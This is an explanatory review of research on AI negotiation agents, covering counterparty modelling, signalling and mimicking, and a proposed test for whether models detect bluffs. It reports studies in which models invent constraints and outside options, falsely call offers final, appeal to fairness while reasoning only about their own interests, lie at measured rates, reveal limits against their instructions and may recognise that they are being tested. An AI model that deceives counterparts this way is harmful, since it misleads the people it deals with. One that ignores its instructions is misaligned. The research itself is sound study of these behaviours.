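Unlike the informed agents in the rice games, Liu's opponent offers exactly the agent's limit once it learns it, and refuses to improve on that offer. In tests with two models, adding one sentence that revealed the limit cost the agent about 30% of its maximum possible gain. If Marta knew that Jonas would pay 920 and held out for it in the same way, his low opening bid would help him little.

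## Inferring, signalling and bluffing in longer negotiations

In the rice games, the agents negotiated only over price. Understanding the other party is more useful when there are several terms to negotiate. Suppose Jonas doesn't much care when he moves in, and he works out that Marta dreads having the flat empty. He can offer to start paying on Monday instead of next month if she lowers the rent to 850. An agent that understood Marta just as well might still gain nothing by offering both to start on Monday and to pay 900.

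Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents trading a car often behave like the second negotiator.

### A car with ten terms

The agents had to agree on a price, a delivery date, a trade-in value, a warranty and six other terms. Each agent had its own random weights for the importance of each term. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. Neither agent, one agent or both received a list of what the other side wanted, sorted into "critical", "important" and "flexible", with 100 negotiations in each condition. The list came with advice, such as never to concede something the other side values without getting something in return.

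Scores run from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract). The averages in the second and third columns cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. The last two columns also include negotiations that ended without one, scored as 0.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal | Buyer, failures as zero | Seller, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
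| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

A seller given a list of what the buyer wanted signed contracts that were better for the buyer and, if anything, worse for itself. The fall in the seller's score from 0.45 to 0.40 could be chance, but the list clearly didn't help the seller much. It may also have caused some deals to fail, though failure rates are noisy. The same set-up without lists failed 13% of the time in one experiment and 5% in another. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1, an informed seller again raised the buyer's score by 0.07 and gained nothing itself, but deals failed no more often.

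The informed agents' reasoning reflected the list. A language model extracted each agent's beliefs about the other side from its reasoning traces. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs named one of the seller's five main priorities and got its direction right. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the prompt contained the answers. Agents without a list also did better than chance, but some priorities are easy to guess, such as a car buyer wanting a low price.

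### Concessions without a return

To find out where the knowledge went, Cosentino and colleagues looked at turns in which an agent moved its offer towards something it believed the other side wanted. They then calculated the agent's *own gain* from the same revision:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Here *K* is the number of top priorities counted, θ<sub>k</sub> is the agent's weight on priority *k*, and Δ<sub>k</sub> is the change in its offer on that term, with each term scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery date. It cuts the price by 0.1 because the buyer wants a lower price. If it also delays delivery by 0.3, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2, or 0.1. If it keeps the delivery date the same, its own gain is −0.05.

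On turns with a concession, own gain was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. This is partly because a seller that cares about price loses own gain whenever it cuts the price, however good its reasons. But the sellers did not make up the loss elsewhere. When the two sides wanted different versions of the car, buyers usually got theirs, and sellers that gave way on the model or interior charged essentially the same price as those that didn't.

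Final prices followed the first price either agent mentioned much more closely than they followed the agents' weights. Cosentino and colleagues show this in a chart of 123 deals for a sedan but give no coefficient. They conclude that the agents adjusted from an opening anchor instead of working out which trades suited them. This is plausible, but only an experiment with randomly set opening prices could show that the opening price caused the final one. People are also prone to anchoring, and the study doesn't compare the agents with people.

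As a remedy, the researchers had both agents name something to concede, something to demand in return and a concrete exchange before each offer. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the second undid the first. Among informed agents, this template raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and brought the contracts no closer to the best available ones.

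The prompts may have caused some of the softness. They told every agent that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable. They also warned that the other party "has HARD CONSTRAINTS they cannot violate", and that repeated refusals could mean a proposal lay outside those constraints. An agent that follows this advice will take a refusal as a report of a real limit, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have taken such refusals at face value without it.

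### Separating and mimicking

Jonas's agent also sends signals, and some of them reveal things he would rather keep private. Game theorists call a party's private information its *type*. Types *separate* when parties of different types behave differently enough for a listener to tell them apart, as Spence's workers did when only the more productive ones got diplomas. A party *mimics* another type when it copies that type's behaviour to avoid being recognized.

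Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested both kinds of behaviour in a supply chain. A shop and a manufacturer negotiate how many units the shop will buy and the total price. Each unit costs the manufacturer 30 to make, and the shop sells it for 60. Only the shop knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, but the manufacturer knows that the two are equally likely.

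A high-demand shop has more to gain from trade, so the manufacturer would like to charge it more. The shop might pretend that demand is low, but it would then get only 40 units and turn away customers. If demand follows a bell curve, the best order, allowing for the risk of unsold stock, creates gains of about 2,160 with a high-demand shop and 960 with a low-demand one. If the manufacturer leaves both types the same share of these gains, a high-demand shop's profits are as follows.

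| Share left to the shop | Profit if it reveals high demand | Profit if it mimics low demand |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1,080 | 720 |
| One tenth | 216 | 336 |

A high-demand shop benefits from mimicking a low-demand one only when honesty would get it less than a fifth of the gains. An impatient shop is in a weak position and gets a small share, so theory predicts more mimicking when the shop is impatient. A low-demand shop wants the manufacturer to believe that its demand really is low. It can distinguish itself by ordering so few units that a high-demand shop would lose too much by copying it.

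Liang and Xu compared language models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, an equilibrium in which both sides update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Under this benchmark, if the buyer opens, its first order reveals whether its demand is high or low, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the proposed contract, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the negotiation in the second round. Each side opens half the time, so negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average.

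### What the models signalled

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 games against copies of themselves. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realized 95.4% of the possible gains, but took 2.98 rounds on average.

Part of the reason was that sellers who opened proposed an order of 60.5 units on average, about midway between the best orders for the two buyer types, so their first offer did little to reveal which type they faced. But games took just as long when the buyer opened, even though buyers' opening orders differed by type, averaging 77.8 units with high demand and 41.6 with low. In those games, the agents seem to have spent the extra rounds haggling over the payment.

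The delay is weak evidence of poor bargaining. The three strongest models took 3.25 rounds and realized 98.9% of the gains, while the three weakest took 2.75 rounds and realized 91.0%. Each extra round in the game reduces the value of a deal by a percentage stated in the prompt, and with that reduction counted, the agents lost about a third of the gains. But two companies whose agents exchange messages within seconds would lose almost nothing from the delay.

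Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify each buyer turn using its public message and private reasoning. These figures are average shares of a buyer's turns, not of negotiations.

| What the buyer was doing | Low-demand buyers | High-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully signalling its type | 64.7% | 21.9% |
| Mimicking the other type | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Pursuing profit without regard to type | 31.8% | 57.5% |

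The types differed in both signalling and mimicking as theory predicts. Buyers that gained from being recognized revealed their type, and those that might gain from disguising it sometimes did so. Mimicking was also more common in more capable models, rising from 4.5% of turns for the weakest group to 11.1% for the strongest.

However, the models mimicked at the wrong times. High-demand buyers did so in 9.2% of turns when they were much less patient than the seller, and in 17.8% when both sides were patient. Liang and Xu interpret this as a failure to adjust to the incentive. The impatient buyers' honesty was partly justified by how much the sellers conceded. These buyers got 40% of the gains, compared with about 13% in equilibrium, and 40% is twice the share below which mimicking becomes worthwhile in the calculation above. But this doesn't explain why patient buyers mimicked more often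 when they had even less reason to.

The public messages were surprisingly reliable about demand. Low-demand buyers revealed their type, directly or by implication, in 52.1% of their turns, while high-demand buyers posed as low-demand in only 4.0%. If those shares are treated as probabilities, a claim of low demand has a likelihood ratio of about 13, so a seller that initially saw a 50% chance of low demand should be 93% sure of it after hearing the claim. Believing such claims was close to the right policy with these buyers, though it would be a poor one with Marta. Liang and Xu do not report how much the sellers believed the messages, so the study measures how models send signals and what deals result, but not how well models detect false signals.

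Messages had little effect on the final terms on average. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share of games ending in a deal fell to 96.4%, and the buyers' average share of the gains rose only slightly, from 53.5% to 54.8%. The effect varied widely between models. Without messages, GPT-4o-mini buyers' share rose from 39.8% to 64.1%, while GPT-5.2 buyers' share rose only from 37.9% to 40.5%. An older, weaker model may therefore be much easier to talk into a worse deal, though the messages could also have affected the sellers' offers.

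### Bluffs and invented alternatives

The agents in the supply-chain games were less honest about other things. A model compared their public messages with their private reasoning in 13,023 buyer and seller turns. In 56.5% of turns, an agent appealed to fairness while its private reasoning was only about its own interests. In 9.4%, it claimed a constraint that did not exist. It falsely called an offer final in only 0.7%, or 91 turns. Liang and Xu warn that nobody has checked the model's labels against human judgement, so small differences between these rates mean little. Still, false final offers seem to have been rare, and an agent that had practised only against opponents like these would have met few of them.

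Models bluff more when price is the only term to negotiate. In *PieArena*, a tournament of 13 models based on business school cases, Zhu and colleagues had a language model judge how often each agent lied. Across the cases, the rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in negotiations over several terms to 50.4% in those over a single price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a single price leaves negotiators to rely on claims about costs, urgency and other offers, which, like Marta's "I cannot go below 900", the opponent can't check.

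One way to bluff is to invent an outside option, as Marta would if no letting agency had offered her anything. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looked for this tactic in negotiations over the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. Each of four small OpenAI models played 100 games against itself, and the paper compared them with people from an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%.

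When selling, three of the four models often revealed their reservation price early, although their instructions forbade it. This was a more basic problem than bluffing too little. Typical deals with two of the models were at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain, while people settled around $230,000. A buyer who knows the seller's limit also doesn't need to be good at detecting bluffs.

Shah and colleagues then gave one side a good or bad outside option and little or much time pressure. With full background information, three of the models produced the same median price whether the seller was strong or weak. With the fourth, o4-mini, the weak seller got more ($235,000) than the strong one ($226,300). These agents knew their own bargaining position but failed to use it, which is a simpler failure than misjudging somebody else's. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not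 negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to support such a general claim.

None of these three studies reports how often a listener challenged a bluff, and no controlled test in the literature seems to count such challenges. Liu's games with false final offers come closest, but he measured the outcome, which can be the same whether a model doubts that the offer is final or simply refuses to concede.

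Tone is another signal that negotiators can fake. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures of performance, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The other agents may have yielded to a confident manner, or people who told their agents to be dominant may also have told them to ask for higher prices. The competition measured results and did not establish which of these happened.

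### Models against people

The strongest evidence against a general weakness comes from GPT-5's negotiations with business students in *PieArena*. GPT-5 got 60% of the gains in the property negotiation, and its advantage did not depend on the special program around the model, because it also beat the students significantly without one. In a separate exercise, 40 students negotiated a job offer with several terms after a semester's course and coaching on this kind of problem. They got 53.8% of the gains and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

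Zhu and colleagues also had copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with each other and measured how much of the maximum joint gain they created. Pairs of students averaged 87%, GPT-5 reached 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 80%. A model that can't turn understanding into moves should have done worse than that, especially in a negotiation where the parties have to trade one term for another.

The researchers then gave each model a harness with two parts, one that tracked the other side's preferences and one that planned goals and tactics for the round. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90% and left GPT-5 almost unchanged at 97%. It helped weaker models more than Cosentino and colleagues' template did, possibly because it kept a running account of the opponent, while the template covered only the next exchange. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the comparison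 is loose.

*PieArena* still doesn't show that GPT-5 can recognize posturing. The researchers recorded deals and lies but did not ask the model which of the students' claims it believed. In the property case, GPT-5 was always the buyer, and a buyer may do very well by ignoring everything a seller says about her limit. The 13 models in the tournament were also a select group. Zhu and colleagues began with 326 and first removed those that failed practical tests, including one in which the right answer was to walk away.

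*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with the 2024 models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and language models up to 62%, but they bargained differently. The models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people made proposals that looked fairer but were refused more often.

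A program designed for the game did better than both, with 74% to 80%. It kept a probability for each value that another player might place on a chip, and ruled out values that did not fit that player's decisions. It took every refusal at face value, assuming that players refuse a trade only if it would make them worse off. This worked because the program was playing copies of itself, which never turned down a good trade to get a better one. People sometimes do, and against them the program would have drawn false conclusions. The players communicated through offers and answers, so no player stated a limit that another could doubt. The game measured trading behaviour and results.

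Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested a friendlier market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and agents then traded the books for them. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. When Anthropic re-ran the market with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The reported results concern preferences and outcomes, and an agent can do well in this setting without spotting a bluff.

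Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relays a statement from Yale about a larger analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale says the analysis gives some of the clearest answers yet about which model wins and why. The notice leaves out the models' names and the winner, so it doesn't yet add any evidence. Its stated subject is again an outcome, namely which model wins.

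### Which weakness remains

The models available in 2026 can send a signal that serves them, as the low-demand buyers did, and they lie readily when haggling over a price, so it is too broad to say that they struggle with strategic signalling. The sellers that gave away their own limits were small models from 2024 and 2025.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that models judge poorly when to reveal, hide or demand something. The supply-chain study covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max as well as weaker models, and its buyers mimicked least when, in theory, they had most reason to. The uncompensated concessions in the car negotiations also support this claim, but they come from two 2025 models with prompts that encouraged agreement. GPT-5's results against trained students suggest that such concessions are not a general problem.

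It also varies considerably between models of similar ability. When Liang and Xu paired the three companies' best models with each other, Gemini 3 Pro explicitly reasoned about which side was better able to wait and opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gains. It ended with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. All the agents had the same information about patience in their prompts, so at least one of them could use it to get a better deal. But the prompts presented that information as fact. If Marta herself told an agent she was in no hurry, the agent would first have to decide whether to believe her, and none of these studies measured how well it would do that.

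## How to test whether a model can detect posturing

A good test would show a model the same stated position from a speaker who means it and from one who doesn't, then check whether the model's beliefs and moves change. A researcher could build one on a modest budget. The main difficulty is finding cases where someone knows for certain whether the speaker was posturing.

### Where the right answers come from

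In a simulated bargain, the researcher assigns each side a private limit and can therefore check whether a claim like "I cannot go below 900" is true. The simulator in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* has two features worth copying. First, agents use one tool to make binding offers and another to send messages, so nobody has to guess whether a price in a message was an offer. Second, in some games the seller's minimum is higher than the buyer's maximum, so no deal is possible and the buyer should leave. Without such games, a test would reward a buyer for treating every refusal as a tactic. The drawback of simulations is that a program or another model writes the lies, so a model that detects them might still miss lies told by a real person, such as a landlord.

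The researcher also has to decide what counts as posturing. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues told the judging model to count only false statements of concrete fact, such as an invented order from a boss or a wrong figure for the speaker's own limit. That judge might not count "900 is my last word", because it describes what Marta will do. A simpler rule is to call a stated position posturing if the speaker would have accepted worse terms. With a scripted seller, the researcher can check this in the script.

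Public disputes provide statements from real speakers with a lot at stake. But even a sincere strike threat may not lead to a strike, so these cases test whether a model can forecast follow-through rather than detect a bluff. Researchers also can't rerun a dispute with one fact changed, although a question set with saved web pages, like BTF-2, lets them edit what the model reads.

Recorded negotiations between people with known limits would be the best material, but there is little of it. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, use CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 conversations in which pairs of people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person has assigned priorities, so a researcher can check a claim such as "water matters most to me". The conversations don't involve prices, so they can't be used to test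 for bluffs about price. Another collection contains 6,682 role-played Craigslist sales, which have prices but no record of the sellers' limits. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) follows earlier work in assuming that a seller would take 70% of the listed price. That assumption may be good enough for scoring deals, but it can't establish that a particular seller was bluffing.

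Players of the board game Diplomacy have labelled their own lies, message by message. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) drew a test sample of 1,000 of these messages, 80 of which contained lies. A detector that labelled every message truthful would be right 92% of the time on this sample, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds lies.

### One statement, two records

For the core of the test, I-cannot-go-below-900 has to appear in two versions of a story that differ in a single fact. Here the fact is Marta's record:

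> Jonas wants to rent a flat for a year and has asked for your advice. The landlord, Marta, asked for 950 a month, and Jonas offered 800. She replied, "I cannot go below 900." Jonas can make one more offer. If Marta refuses it, he will rent another flat, which would leave him as well off as paying 920 for this one. In each of her last ten lettings, Marta named a figure she said she could not go below, and the tenant then offered 50 less. She refused **nine** of those offers and accepted **one**.

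The second version is identical except that Marta refused one of those offers and accepted nine. The model then answers three questions. If Jonas offers 850, how likely is Marta to refuse? Why might she have said she cannot go below 900? Should Jonas pay 900 or offer 850?

To calculate the right answer to the first question, the researcher needs a rule for generating landlords. Suppose the simulator gives each landlord a fixed chance of meaning what she says, with every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, and generates all her lettings from it. If she refused *r* of *n* earlier offers, then

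$$P(\text{refuses the next}) = \frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 10/12, or 83%, for the Marta who usually refused, and 2/12, or 17%, for the one who usually gave way. For a third version that leaves out her record, the answer should be 50%. The prompt should describe the rule, because a model that didn't know it could reasonably answer 90% and 10%.

The best move also changes. Jonas's gains and losses are the same as before, so he should offer 850 only if the chance of a refusal is below about 71%. He should therefore pay 900 in the first version and offer 850 in the second. A model that always haggles or always pays will get one version wrong.

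Other pairs can vary what Marta stands to gain, what backing down would cost her, or how she hedges.

| What differs | Reason to doubt "I cannot go below 900" | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The speaker manages the flat for its owner and earns a share of the rent | She earns a fixed fee for letting it quickly |
| Cost | Nothing happens to her if she accepts less | She owes her brother 2,000 if she accepts less |
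| Record | She accepted nine of ten lower offers | She accepted one of ten |
| Hedge | "…but ring me on Friday." | "…and I'm away until Friday." |

The hedge changes the wording slightly, so the other version needs a harmless clause of about the same length. Some evidence supports including hedges in the test. *Malleable Lies* examined what contestants on a television game show said before choosing whether to cooperate for a large prize. Those whose statements were conditional or only implied cooperation were less likely to cooperate. The proposed explanation is that people who dislike lying prefer words they can later defend as true.

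Only the record pair has an exact right answer, unless the researcher programs the rates. For the other pairs, the researcher can check whether the model's estimate moves in the right direction.

A model could still do well on these pairs by trusting Marta less whenever the story contains something unflattering about her. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, dealt with a similar shortcut in a test of whether models know when to use a tool. They crossed two tools with two situations, so that a humidifier was right for a dry room and wrong for a damp one, and a dehumidifier was the reverse. The same can be done with two statements and two facts about Marta:

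| | She moves abroad on Friday and has no other taker | An agency will take the flat at 900 whenever she likes |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot go below 900." | Doubt it | Believe it |
| "I need an answer by Friday." | Believe it | Doubt it |

A model that has simply learned to distrust landlords in a hurry, or the phrase "I cannot", will get only half of these cases right.

### Belief, explanation and move

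The researcher should ask the three questions in separate conversations, because asking a model what it believes can change the move it makes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker tries to match the hider's choice and the hider tries to avoid a match. GPT-5.4, hiding from a sophisticated opponent, scored 9 points more per match when it was required to describe the opponent's strategy and predict its next choice. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 27 to 32 points in a similar comparison against a much simpler opponent, although those games also differed in other ways.

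A good result doesn't prove that a model understood its opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

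The explanation is the least reliable of the three answers. Asking why Marta might have said something hints that she had a reason other than its being true, so a model may mention her motive even if that motive played no part in its advice to Jonas. The explanation is mainly useful for checking whether the model can identify what she was trying to achieve.

### Catching bluffs without accusing everyone

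Suppose a researcher gives two models 100 bluffs and 100 sincere statements. Model A flags 80 of the bluffs and 75 of the sincere statements as posturing, while model B flags 60 of the bluffs and 20 of the sincere statements. Model A catches more bluffs, but model B is better at telling bluffs from sincere statements, because A flags both at nearly the same rate.

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, separates the two qualities. It assumes that each statement gives the judge some amount of evidence of a bluff, and that the judge flags the statement when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence for bluffs and for sincere statements, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov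 (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard guide to the formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of bluffs the model flags, and *F* is the share of sincere statements it flags. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
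| Bluffs flagged, *H* | 80% | 60% |
| Sincere statements flagged, *F* | 75% | 20% |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| *z*(*F*) | 0.674 | −0.842 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.76 | +0.29 |

A's sensitivity is close to zero, as it would be with random flagging. Its negative criterion means that it tends to flag statements, while B somewhat tends not to. With 100 statements of each kind, the margin of error on each sensitivity is roughly ±0.4, so B clearly does better than chance, but this test couldn't show that A does.

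Jonas also learns more from B's flags than from A's. A is about 1.07 times (0.80/0.75) as likely to flag a bluff as a sincere statement, while B is three times as likely. If Jonas thought there was a 50% chance that Marta was bluffing, a flag from A should raise his estimate to 52%, and a flag from B should raise it to 75%.

Overall accuracy would not reliably identify the better model. If half the statements are bluffs, A is right 52.5% of the time and B 70%. If nine in ten are bluffs, A is right 74.5% of the time and B only 62%, and a model that always answered "bluff" would beat both with 90%. A collection of failed forecasts or famous bluffs is likely to be skewed toward bluffs in this way.

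Even a sensitive model will raise many false alarms when lies are rare. In the sample of Diplomacy messages, model B would flag 48 of the 80 lies and 184 of the 920 other messages, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct.

Dong and colleagues found two models with similar accuracy and opposite faults on a benchmark about when to call a tool. With tool and no-tool cases counted equally, Gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini scored 64%. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues also changed several models' criteria by altering their internal activity, without significantly changing their sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for models that had been too ready. Prompting a bargaining agent to be suspicious could work the same way,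 helping a trusting model and harming a cynical one without making either better at telling bluffs from sincere positions.

The criterion can also change between versions of a model. In Dong and colleagues' test, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B of the same size were on opposite sides of the neutral point. A company should retest its bargaining agent after an update.

### Comparing estimates with the right answer

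A yes-or-no flag discards information, because a model raises the same flag whether it puts the chance of a bluff at 51% or 99%. In a pilot for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message fairly well. When an AI message and a human one were picked at random, the AI message had the higher rating between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its ratings carried useful information, but its threshold for answering "AI" was far too high.

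With probabilities, a researcher can also measure whether a model changes its mind by the right amount. Let *p*₁ be its estimate that Marta will refuse 850 when her record is reliable and *p*₂ its estimate when the record is unreliable, and let *p*₁* and *p*₂* be the correct answers. One useful measure compares the two changes in log odds:

$$\text{responsiveness} = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_1) - \operatorname{logit}(p_2)}{\operatorname{logit}(p_1^*) - \operatorname{logit}(p_2^*)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

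A model that ignores the record scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. When the correct estimates are 83% and 17%, a model that answers 60% and 40% scores 0.25, because it has moved in the right direction but only a quarter as far as it should. A model that answers 90% and 70% scores 0.42. It responds more to the record, but it is also too trusting, because both of its estimates are well above 50% while the correct ones are evenly spaced around it.

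Comparing a model's estimate with the correct probability also removes luck from the assessment, but this is only possible in simulations, where the researcher knows the rates. In public disputes, the researcher knows only the outcome, so a fair assessment needs many more cases.

The researcher should also vary the base rate. If one version of a prompt says that 50% of landlords bluff and another says 80%, the odds of a bluff rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the model's odds should also quadruple. Laubrock varied the base rate in this way for the authorship of texts. Base models generally shifted their odds too little, while most post-trained models shifted them too much. An agent that overreacts might see bluffs too readily after reading that bluffing is common.

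### Controls

Most of the necessary controls are changes to the story or the set-up.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Marta says that 900 is her limit, or Jonas says so, or a neutral record does | Deference to the user passing for trust in the counterpart |
| Length | The same facts appear in a short note or deep in a long thread | Overlooking a clue passing for misjudging it |
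| Named incentive | One added sentence explains what Marta would gain from being believed | Inability to use a motive, if the model merely failed to notice it |
| No messages | The offers stay the same but the talk disappears | Losses that come from the offers alone |
| Scripted opponent | A program fixes Marta's offers before a model writes her words | Tougher bargaining passing for a successful lie |
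| Leaked outcomes | Invented names, or disputes that ended after the model's training | Remembering what happened |

The added sentence about incentives must appear in both the sincere version and the bluff. Otherwise, a general rise in suspicion would look like better detection of bluffs.

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with a reversed question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. In four of them, apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for answering "No". A test of posturing could ask half the time whether Marta will accept 850 and half the time whether she will refuse it.

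People should answer the same questions as the model, with the same information, because the task may be hard for them too. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports on games of Diplomacy that people played alongside Cicero, an AI player. The human players sent each other 45 deliberate lies and correctly identified five. They might do better in a test that asked about one message at a time, since during the games they were busy playing and lies were very rare. Still, without a human comparison, someone who tested a model on those messages might fault it for missing lies that people also miss.

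Models may also recognize a test. A story in which a landlord's last ten lettings all followed the same pattern looks like an exam question, and a model that notices this could look for a trick that it wouldn't look for in a real conversation. Laubrock cites a study of one model whose internal states reflected, even before post-training, whether it was being evaluated, and did so more strongly after fine-tuning. A researcher can hide some pairs among ordinary requests for help with emails and contracts, and compare the answers with those from the bare version. If the model is much more sceptical in the bare version, its score there is weak evidence of how it will treat Marta.

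Two people should grade a sample of the explanations without knowing which version each came from, and the researcher should report how much they agree beyond chance. If each grader marks 90% of the explanations as recognizing Marta's motive, they will agree 82% of the time even if they grade at random. An automated judge needs the same check, because one rarely matched a human grader in the grocery bargaining games.

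### What existing tests isolate

No published test seems to combine matched statements with separate scores for belief and action. Several do isolate part of the problem.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TERMS-Bench, the benchmark in which models earned less when a scripted opponent's tone was informative. Because the opponent is scripted, researchers can also find out where a model loses money. In some games the model has to infer the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude. In others it receives the correct probabilities, calculated with Bayes' rule, or the true values. The researchers compare the model's results in each case with those of a computed, near-optimal strategy. The table breaks down two models' losses.

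| Change | Part of the loss | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own inferences to the correct probabilities | Poor inference | 18% | −6% |
| From the correct probabilities to the true values | Uncertainty | 53% | 8% |
| From the true values to the best strategy | Poor use of the facts | 29% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, bargained badly even when it knew everything about the opponent. For Opus 4.6, missing information was the larger problem. But the first two rows are hard to separate, because a model that can't use a list of probabilities gains nothing from receiving one. Its own poor inferences will then appear harmless. TERMS-Bench also varies how well the opponent's wording reflects its attitude, which is different from varying whether a stated limit is true.

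Supplying correct beliefs helped more in hide-and-seek than in TERMS-Bench. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 67% of 54 decisions on its own and in 96% when they told it what the opponent believed. Its own estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than answering 50% every time. The difference between the benchmarks may come from the games, since a correct belief in hide-and-seek leads almost directly to a move, while a buyer who knows Marta's limit still has to plan a series of offers.

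Cui and Lin tested whether a model's moves follow from its stated beliefs. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to state, at every turn of a CaSiNo negotiation, the probability of each of the six possible orderings of the other person's priorities. Its stated beliefs had an average error of 0.114 on a version of the Brier score, compared with 0.139 for giving all six the same probability, so they contained some information. But its moves hardly depended on them. At 181 decision points, Cui and Lin compared the model's move with the one a planning program would choose given the model's stated beliefs. The two moves differed in 67 of the 116 cases where the ordering the model rated most likely was correct (58%), and in 38 of the 65 cases where it was wrong (also 58%).

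They then overwrote the stated belief before the model chose its move. Inserting the correct ordering changed 1.5% of the moves, and inserting a wrong one changed 1.8%. The model had learned to report beliefs and make moves more or less separately, perhaps because it was trained to imitate examples of both. Larger models may connect the two better. Still, if a model states a sensible probability that Marta will refuse, a researcher should overwrite that figure and see whether the model's advice changes.

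*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game called MixTalk, in which one model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another estimates the truth. The second model can check some parts of the description, at a cost, but not others. The scoring measures both scepticism, which means departing from what the speaker claimed, and paranoia, which means departing from a claim that was true. In the smaller version of the game, GPT-5-mini scored 0.56 for scepticism and 0.22 for paranoia, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.42 and 0.11. So a larger share of GPT-5-mini's scepticism was about true claims.

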